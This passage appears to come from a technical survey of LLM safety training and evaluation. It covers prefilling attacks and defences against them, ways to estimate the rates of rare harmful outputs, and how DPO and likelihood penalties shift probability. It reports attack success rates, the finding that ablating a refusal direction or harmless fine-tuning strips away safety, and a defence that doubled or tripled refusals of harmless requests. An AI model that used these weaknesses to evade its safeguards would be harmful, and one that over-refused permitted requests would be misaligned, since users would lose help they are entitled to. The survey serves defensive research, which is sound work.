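| Version | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery-trained | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Original, turn marker inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Original, classifier on internal state | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

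Recovery training had an effect well beyond the 100 tokens that the original recipe covers. In Young's terms, the rise in the refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.4% to 58.1% is an increase of 5.8 in log-odds. Reaching 99.9% would take another 6.6, so by this measure the training got a little less than halfway to that rate.

The improvement was also easy to lose. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions reduced the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Many developers fine-tune models on harmless data, so they could undo the improvement unintentionally.

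The last two rows use the marker that opens the model's turn. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse immediately after this marker, so inserting it again recreates the situation in which the model learned to refuse. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, a program copies the unfinished answer, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses in those tokens, the program returns the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues with the original. The method requires no training and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 harmful tokens.

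The method works less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. The version in the last row still works on these models. It stops the answer if a linear classifier detects harm in the model's internal state at the inserted marker. Detection stayed near 100% for prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma-2-9B, detection with 100-token prefixes stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and the classifier flagged only 0.4% of answers to harmless questions that sound harmful.

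The first two rows count refusal phrases in the model's own continuation, whereas the last counts how often a classifier stopped the answer. The classifier doesn't change the model's distribution $\pi$, so $q(x,p)$ for the model alone is as high as before. The complete system is safer, but only while its operator keeps the classifier running. Someone who downloads the model can leave it out, as with any other output classifier.

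A refusal after 500 harmful tokens achieves nothing if the text already contains usable instructions, which is why the every-prefix promise excludes such prefixes. An attacker who supplied the 500 tokens already had them. The experiment is most useful for showing how recovery depends on depth. In practice, a defence has to act earlier, and if it checks only at intervals, some harmful tokens can reach the user before the answer stops.

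### When the harmful text comes later

Recovery training places the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested answers that begin as refusals and switch to a short harmful passage at a random point. A guarantee about every prefix must cover these answers too, but neither ordinary refusal data nor recovery data contain them. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful passage in more than 75% of cases, so a long refusal at the start gave them little protection.

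Lyu and colleagues then trained on such prefixes, using the hardest ones they could find cheaply. For each request, the procedure puts a harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal. It scores each resulting prefix $s$ by

$$\frac{1}{m}\log \pi(h' \mid s) \;-\; \max_{r'} \frac{1}{|r'|}\log \pi(r' \mid s),$$

where $h'$ is the next $m$ tokens of the harmful answer and $r'$ is one of four short refusal openings. A high score means that the model gives the harmful continuation a higher probability per token than any of the refusals. The procedure picks the prefix with the highest score and trains the model to write the refusal after it. The training loss is still a sum over tokens, but it concentrates on the worst of 32 prefixes instead of their average, which is closer in spirit to a promise about every prefix.

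They compared this method with recovery training and with extra training on ordinary refusals, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful text was 50 tokens long in both methods that used it.

| Extra training | 25 harmful tokens, placed later | 100 harmful tokens, placed later | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 harmful tokens at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
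| Recovery training | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Later harmful passages | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Recovery training helped with later passages too, but far less than training on them did. Training on later passages protected the start of the answer nearly as well as recovery training did. This was less so for Gemma-2-9B, where attacks with 100 harmful tokens at the start succeeded 29.2% of the time after training on later passages and 22.6% after recovery training.

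Prefix length mattered again. After recovery training, attacks that placed text at the start of the answer succeeded 9.0% of the time with 50 tokens, the length used in training, and 20.9% of the time with 100. Qi and colleagues trained on prefixes of random length, which may avoid some of this increase, but any training recipe has a maximum prefix length.

Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that drops the subject without using one of those phrases counts as harmful. This may partly explain why their rates are higher than those of Qi and colleagues, who used the same requests but had GPT-4 judge the answers. Before recovery training, Qi and colleagues measured 56.1% for 20 tokens and 57.0% for 40, while Lyu and colleagues measured 75.3% for 25. The comparison is rough because the model Lyu and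 colleagues tested had extra refusal training.

A keyword test can also count a recovery that didn't happen, as when the model writes "I cannot" and then returns to the harmful instructions. For a safety guarantee, this is worse than missing a real recovery because it makes the model look safer than it is. A judge that reads the complete continuation can catch such cases, though it also makes errors.

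### Training without harmful prefixes

Two defences from 2026 improve resistance to prefilling without building any answers that change course. Coalson and Hong start from the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the space of internal activations, and that suppressing this direction makes the model comply. They want refusal to be fail-closed, an engineering term for a system that denies access when one of its parts fails. Their procedure finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the activations and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far.

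The training applies a per-token loss to complete refusals of harmful requests, and its examples never continue from a harmful opening. But Coalson and Hong tested the models by prefilling the first 5 to 25 tokens of compliant answers, and used a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers to judge the results. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

The 21.7% average is misleading because the models behaved so differently. For Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, attack success was at most 5.5% and hardly changed with prefix length. For Llama3-8B, it was between 83.5% and 87.5%, which alone accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points.

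Llama3-8B almost never turned back after a compliant opening, although by other measures the method worked best on this model. Six attacks through the prompt succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models. Even with all ten directions removed, it complied with only 1% of harmful requests. So having many independent ways to refuse at the start of an answer doesn't ensure that a model will turn back once it has begun to comply. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training against prefilling.

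The other defence is the three-stage curriculum of Kumar and colleagues, which orders DPO pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages. To rank the pairs, they have the model answer each request before training. A pair counts as easy if this answer is more like the safe answer than the unsafe one, and as hard if it is more like the unsafe one.

Updating the reference model may be what helps later tokens. The DPO gradient for a pair is scaled by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the total inside the logistic function. This factor shrinks as $z$ grows and is only 0.7% at $z = 5$. Resetting the reference to the current model returns $z$ to zero and the factor to 50%. Kumar and colleagues observed that the gap between safe and unsafe answers jumped whenever they updated the reference, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

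The method lowered the success rate of five attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with standard DPO, across three models with three training runs each. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the attacks succeeded. Prefilling was one of the five attacks, but the average does not show how much the method helps against it specifically. The starting models had their built-in safety behaviour removed beforehand, so the gain could be different for models that keep their developer's safety training.

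### Making the early decision explicit

All of these methods are meant to spread safety over more of the answer or more of the model. *ShallowDefend* instead takes as given that a short passage near the start determines the rest, and aims to get that passage right by having the model write down whether it will comply or refuse before it replies.

Because the decision is an explicit label, a simple rule can compute the reward. The training conversations are built from requests that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless. In the version without an outside judge, an answer earns a reward of 1 if the final decision is correct for the request and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the reply is safe. This version assumes that the reply will be consistent with the decision, and before any training, forcing the decision to "refuse" did produce a safe reply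 in every case. A second version adds the option of redirecting the user safely and uses a classifier to judge the reply.

The researchers tested both versions on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe answers across five test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. On MHJ, the most difficult set, the shares were only 58.5% and 75.2%.

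The models also refused more harmless requests. On one test of questions that only look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. On another, Llama's rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would not notice the extra refusals.

An explicit decision offers no protection if the caller can prefill it, because the reply follows the decision no matter who wrote it. The method therefore suits providers that let only the model write the start of each answer. Where callers can write the opening, as they can with open-weight models, the later tokens still need their own protection.

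## How often does sampling lead to a rare harmful output?

A model can also write a harmful opening without any attacker, because it samples its tokens at random. Sampling a different token at one position can lead to a different output, which is called branching. For example, if two people send the same burglary request, one may get a refusal and the other instructions.

### Finding the token where an answer branched

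One way to find the branching point is to cut off a finished answer after each token and have the model complete each prefix $p$ many times. The share of harmful completions estimates $q(x, p)$, the risk after that prefix. A jump in this share from one prefix to the next shows that the added token changed the risk.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for the final answers of GPT-3.5, an older model. They took 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had the model write one answer to each question. At every position in that answer, they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations after each token. A second model then extracted the final answers. The whole procedure used about a million tokens per question.

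In one example, GPT-3.5 first had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely final answer up to the 34th token. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. In a mathematics problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis.

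Bigelow and colleagues call such positions forking tokens. Using a statistical test for abrupt changes, they found at least one forking token in 63% of answers to a word puzzle, 27% to 43% of answers in mathematics and question answering, 7% of short stories, and none of the answers about coin flips.

They also estimated how likely a sampled answer is to avoid every token that would greatly change the outcome. If such tokens have a total probability of $h_t$ at position $t$, this probability is

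$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t).$$

The paper gives $1-\prod h_t$ instead, but that would rise with length, and the plotted values fall. The averages for the seven tasks were between 13% and 33%, so most sampled answers would contain at least one fork. These figures may be too low because the researchers weighted each continuation by its probability, although sampling already favours probable continuations. A few continuations can therefore dominate an estimate and exaggerate the changes.

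This design would usually miss rare harmful outputs. An opening with a probability of 0.001 falls below the 5% cutoff, and a harmful output with a one-in-a-thousand chance would rarely appear among 30 continuations.

An approach that takes less computation is to look for positions with high entropy, where the model is unsure of the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens in mathematical reasoning have high entropy, and that the highest values typically occur at words that connect two steps. However, a model can also be unsure between two wordings with the same meaning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and therefore tests candidate tokens by sampling continuations. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan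 the solution. Entropy is even less useful for finding rare harm. If a model refuses with probability 0.999 and complies with probability 0.001, the entropy is only 0.008 nats, even though this choice determines whether the output is harmful.

These studies of single tokens are about reasoning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), for example, found that 83% of its forking points in competition mathematics lay within or right after a key step. The evidence on safety outcomes concerns longer stretches of text. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four open-weight models that reason in writing before answering. They sampled eight reasoning texts per request, cut each one off at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each point. From the refusal rate $r$ at each point, they computed $4r(1-r)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when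 the outcome is always the same. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which is roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

So the early reasoning largely determines whether these models refuse. But a prefix that leads to refusal 95% of the time still leaves a 5% chance of compliance, which is fifty times the rate allowed by a tolerance of one in a thousand. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) outlines a procedure for finding the exact token at which a joke turns toxic, but doesn't measure how common such tokens are.

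### Greedy decoding follows one path

If a harmful opening has a probability of 49% and a refusal has 51%, a test that uses greedy decoding never shows the harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found a gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling in all five safety-trained models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer.

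| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples.

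With so many samples, rare mistakes by the judge matter too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find an apparent failure for 63% of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than this. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers. Its error rate on other models' answers could be higher.

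### Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $\tau$, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

If there are only two possible openings, a harmful one and a refusal, temperature divides the log-odds between them by $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ therefore makes the harmful opening less likely on requests where its probability is below 50% and more likely on requests where it is above 50%.

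| Harmful opening at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75% |

In a test with one request of each kind, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower the average risk from 45% to 39% but increase the risk on the safer request 31-fold. A stable average therefore does not show that the rate of rare failures is stable.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measured such averages. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed little with temperature, while that of GPT-OSS 20B fell as the temperature rose. But *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the sampling settings alone substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. An attacker who tries many settings also collects many samples, so the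 attack's success rate does not isolate the effect of temperature.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes checking the greedy answer first. If that answer begins as a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the program samples as usual. Someone who repeats a refused request therefore gets the same refusal each time. The method can't help when the greedy answer complies with a harmful request.

Other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. If a model had a 0.999 probability of starting with a refusal and a 0.001 probability of starting with a harmful opening, this setting would remove the harmful opening. A test with this setting would therefore find no harm from that opening, but a user who samples from the full distribution could still get it.

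### What a test without failures proves

If $k$ independent answers each have a risk of $q$, they are all harmless with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-q)^k \approx 1-e^{-kq}.$$

The expected number of harmful answers, $kq$, is close to this chance only while it is far below 1.

The probability that a user gets a harmful answer by repeating a request depends on how the risk is spread across requests, as well as on the average risk. Suppose two models have an average risk of 0.1%. The first has this risk on every request, while the second always answers harmfully on one request in a thousand and never on the others. If a user picks a request at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the probability of getting at least one harmful answer is 63% with the first model and 0.1% with the second.

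The same formula gives a bound from a clean test. A model with risk $q$ produces $n$ harmless answers in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 samples would contain no failures less than 5% of the time.

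The bound's scope depends on how the tester chose the prompts. If all 3,000 answers are responses to one request, the bound limits the risk on that request. If the test instead takes ten answers to each of 300 requests, it limits only the average risk over those requests. The risk on the riskiest request could still be as high as 26%, because a request with that risk would produce ten harmless answers 5% of the time.

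The bound also doesn't apply to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested model. They estimated that Phi-4's risk of a harmful output was about one in a million on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on one of its rewordings.

The sampling settings must also match, and the bound covers only harm that the judge can detect. Even then, a bound of 0.1% per answer is too weak if a user can ask 1,000 times. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in 1,000 attempts is at most one in a thousand, a tester would need about three million clean answers to that request.

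### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

When a test is too small to contain the failures that matter, one option is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts it does contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt the score

$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log q(x)\big),$$

which rises with the risk. They assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

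Suppose the highest risk is typically $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the assumption is that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the highest risk is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the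 risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way to give the same instructions. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same distribution.

Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They argue that no forecasting method can solve this if the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones. Instead, they fine-tune the model so that its highest risks follow the line. In a game where a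 model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risks.

### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling makes the rare event frequent and then corrects for the change. The tester samples answers from a second distribution $\rho$, under which harm is more common, and computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\rho(y_i \mid x)}\,h(x,y_i).$$

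If a harmful text has probability one in a million under the original model and one half under $\rho$, each occurrence counts as two millionths of a failure. The average is correct as long as $\rho$ can produce every harmful text that the original model can.

The estimate can still be far off because each answer's weight is a product over its tokens. If $\rho$ gives every token of a 500-token harmful answer 1% less probability than the original model does, that answer has a weight of about 150. Most tests will miss such answers and give an estimate that is too low, while a few will include one and give an estimate that is far too high.

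Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs make a given token the model's most probable next token. This is a much simpler problem than estimating how often a model gives harmful answers. Their models had only one to four layers. They ran about four billion inputs to find the true rates, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They compared estimation methods that could each run the model only 65,536 times, and two versions of importance sampling did best.

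They also tried to estimate the rate without finding any input that triggers the token. This method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different runs, so that $n$ runs give $n^2$ artificial samples. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which mainly causes overestimates for rare events. Importance sampling over inputs often underestimates the rarest tokens, because it finds no trigger for them and returns zero. The paper instead splits the event into a series of easier levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. For example, six levels with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a million.

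Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole harmful answers. To obtain $\rho$, they made the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They could also use this unsafe version for only the first tokens and let the original model write the rest, which keeps the importance weights more stable. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in ten thousand.

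In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) obtain $\rho$ by changing the model's parameters. Training makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps $\rho$ close to the original model. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities down to $10^{-9}$ on GPT-2 and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events where a particular token appears in the text, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 128 samples typically gave estimates within a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs. These events were easier to define than harm, and the method needs a training signal that guides the model towards the event.

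In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy prefixes that seem likely to lead to harmful outputs and drop some of the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers have a suspicious opening. They can replace these 10 with 500 copies that share the original 1% weight equally, so each copy counts for 0.002%. If five of these copies turn harmful and no other answer does, the estimated risk is 0.01%. The estimate is correct on average however they group the prefixes, but good grouping reduces the noise.

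For a small story-writing model with a toxic-output rate of 0.00124%, the best versions of the estimation method gave estimates that averaged within 5% of this rate. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself. The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The tests also included Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate.

| Type of harmful request | Rate from 10,000 plain samples | Estimate by Liu and colleagues | Estimate with the method of Angell and colleagues |
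|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

The first two rates are high enough to estimate by plain sampling. With 1,024 ordinary samples, the standard error for disinformation would be 0.50 percentage points, about the same as the spread of 0.52 points that Liu and colleagues report for their method. Their method is more precise in the third row, where its spread was 0.07 points and the standard error of plain sampling would be 0.16.

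Researchers can check such estimates only where they know the true rate, either because brute-force sampling is feasible or because the event is simple enough that they can calculate its probability. Harmful answers from a large model at rates near one in a million usually meet neither condition. For one request to Phi-4, Angell and colleagues' method gave a risk of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. At that rate, brute-force sampling would produce an average of one harmful answer in about 200 billion.

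## Where does probability go when a loss pushes a text down?

When a test reveals a harmful answer, developers can train the model to make that answer less probable. Which other answers become more probable depends on how the model computes probabilities.

### One step of a likelihood penalty

The softmax function turns the logit $z_i$ of each option $i$ into a probability, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A likelihood penalty on option $y$ minimises

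$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative is $1-p_y$ for the logit of $y$ and $-p_i$ for every other logit. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore makes these changes:

$$z_y \to z_y - \eta(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

The other logits all rise, each in proportion to the probability its option already had. Suppose a model has three possible answers to the burglary request: a set of instructions, a paraphrase of them, and a refusal. The developer penalises the exact wording of the first answer and takes one step with $\eta = 1$.

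| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 60% | +0.6 | 81% |
| Penalised wording | 30% | −0.7 | 11% |
| Refusal | 10% | +0.1 | 8% |

The penalised wording becomes much rarer, but the total probability of instructions rises from 90% to 92%. The refusal's logit rises too, but by so much less than the paraphrase's that the refusal's probability falls. After a second step, the probabilities are 93%, 2% and 5%.

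For a small step, the log-probability of any option $i$ other than $y$ changes by

$$\eta\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

In the example, the squared probabilities sum to 0.46. The paraphrase gains probability because 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is more than 0.46. The refusal loses probability because 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is less.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that when only a model's last layer can change, the penalised option always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. If all options start out equally probable, the others gain equally. If one of the others already has most of the probability, the rest tend to lose probability to it.

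By the same arithmetic, a penalty can also make the refusal more likely. If the refusal starts at 60% and the paraphrase at 10%, one step raises the refusal to 81%. The refusal also rises, but only from 10% to 12%, if the penalised wording is the most common answer at 60% and the paraphrase starts at 30%. A penalty is thus much safer on a model that already refuses most of the time than on one that mostly complies.

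Penalising a text that the model almost never writes can also do damage. Suppose the penalised wording has negligible probability, other instructions have 70% and the refusal has 30%. The step has almost no probability to redistribute, but it still raises the other two logits by 0.7 and 0.3, so the refusal falls to 22%.

These examples treat whole answers as options in a single softmax, while a real model has one softmax for each token. They also change every logit separately, but in a real network all answers share the same parameters, so a penalty on one wording may lower its paraphrases too. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) assumes instead that the penalty lowers only the penalised logit. The other answers then keep their proportions to each other, and as the penalised wording disappears, the paraphrase approaches 86% and the refusal 14%. The total for instructions falls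 a little, but the paraphrase still takes most of the freed probability. There is some evidence of this in real models, where *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation at first raised the probability of likely paraphrases.

Limiting the probabilities of individual tokens is enough to make verbatim reproduction of a text unlikely. If training caps the probability of the unwanted next token at one half at each of 20 positions, the model reproduces the complete text with a probability of at most one in a million. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, but the bound does not cover paraphrases.

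### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a gentler penalty to stop models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token $c$, the loss is $-\log(1-p_c)$. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log p_c$ multiplied by $p_c/(1-p_c)$, so it shrinks as the token becomes improbable. This avoids the damage from penalising something the model almost never writes, but the step has the same direction as before. In the first example the factor is 0.43, and one step still lowers the refusal's probability from 10% to 9.5%.

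In the token-level version, Welleck and colleagues added this penalty to the usual loss on training text. It applied to every token that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. In what they call the sequence-level version, the model wrote 100-token continuations by greedy decoding, and the penalty applied to tokens in repeated phrases. This loss is still a sum over tokens, with no score for the complete output, but its prefixes come from the model's own text.

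They tested both versions on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences in greedy text | Next-token predictions that repeat a recent token |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.2% | 62.7% |
| Penalty on training text | 28.3% | 57.7% |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 13.7% | 60.9% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 55.9% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.6% | 48.7% |

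The last column measures predictions on human-written prefixes. The penalty on the model's own text barely changed those predictions, but it cut repetition in the generated text by more than two thirds after only 1,500 updates. A per-token loss can evidently greatly change whole outputs if it acts on prefixes that the model produces.

Repetition is an easy case, though, because most alternatives to a repeated word are acceptable. Where the probability goes matters much more for burglary instructions, since the most likely alternative may be a paraphrase of them.

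### When the preferred answer loses probability too

DPO pairs each rejected answer with a preferred one, which solves the problem in the simple model. Suppose the refusal is the preferred answer and the particular wording is the rejected one. In the gradient of $\log p_w - \log p_l$, the terms for all other options cancel, so one step raises the refusal's logit by 1, lowers the rejected wording's by 1 and leaves the paraphrase's unchanged. The refusal's probability rises from 10% to 28%.

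The preferred answer often becomes less probable during DPO. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.01%, the loss decreases, while the total probability of all other answers rises from 80% to 99%.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one reply over another. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

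| Model | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Probability of the preferred reply | Some replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the meaning stays the same. In the other rows, some probability went to replies with the opposite meaning.

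This happens because of how the network computes its logits. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a simplified example, each vector is a single number that measures agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so a step of size 1 changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. If their probabilities start at 5%, 85% and 10%, they end at about 1%, 53% and 46%. Real vectors have many more dimensions, and training changes them too, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same inner products influence which tokens gain probability.

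For longer answers, the internal states matter as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the positions of the preferred answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive the score

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the groups with low scores the preferred answers gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

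Their safety experiment had a worse outcome than the one-word tests suggest. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, had each write two answers per request, and used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the preferred one. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new requests. The training did not target helpfulness, so the drops were not the result of a compromise between helpfulness and safety.

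Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the model itself generates the rejected answers, because it does not start out giving them low probability. Razin and colleagues used answer pairs generated by the starting models, but this precaution was not enough when the two answers in a pair were too similar.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive a condition for when the two answers move together. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change by approximately

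$$\Delta_w = C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta_l = C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive. Each change depends on both gradients, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The gap never shrinks, because $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, but either answer can move in the wrong direction.

Suppose the gradient has length 2 for the preferred answer and 3 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 4.8. With $C = 1$, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one's by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2, so both fall. If the lengths are swapped, the preferred answer gains 4.2 and the rejected one gains 0.8. This second case may be worse for safety training, because the loss falls while the harmful answer becomes more probable. When Yuan and colleagues trained models with DPO to write summaries,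 both log-probabilities ended higher for Mistral 7B and lower for Llama-3 8B.

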